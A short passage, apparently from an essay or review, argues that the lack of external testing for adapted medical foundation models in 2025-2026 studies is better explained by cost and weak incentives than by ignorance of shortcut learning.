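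Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for missing external tests in studies from 2025 and 2026. By then shortcut learning had a name, a large literature and several well-known medical examples, yet at least two thirds of the adapted foundation models in Phuntsho's review had no confirmed external test. Some of those studies were too preliminary to need one. For the rest, cost and weak rewards for testing are more plausible reasons than ignorance. Nobody has separated the effects of cost and rewards. That would require comparing researchers who had free outside data but faced different demands from journals or regulators.
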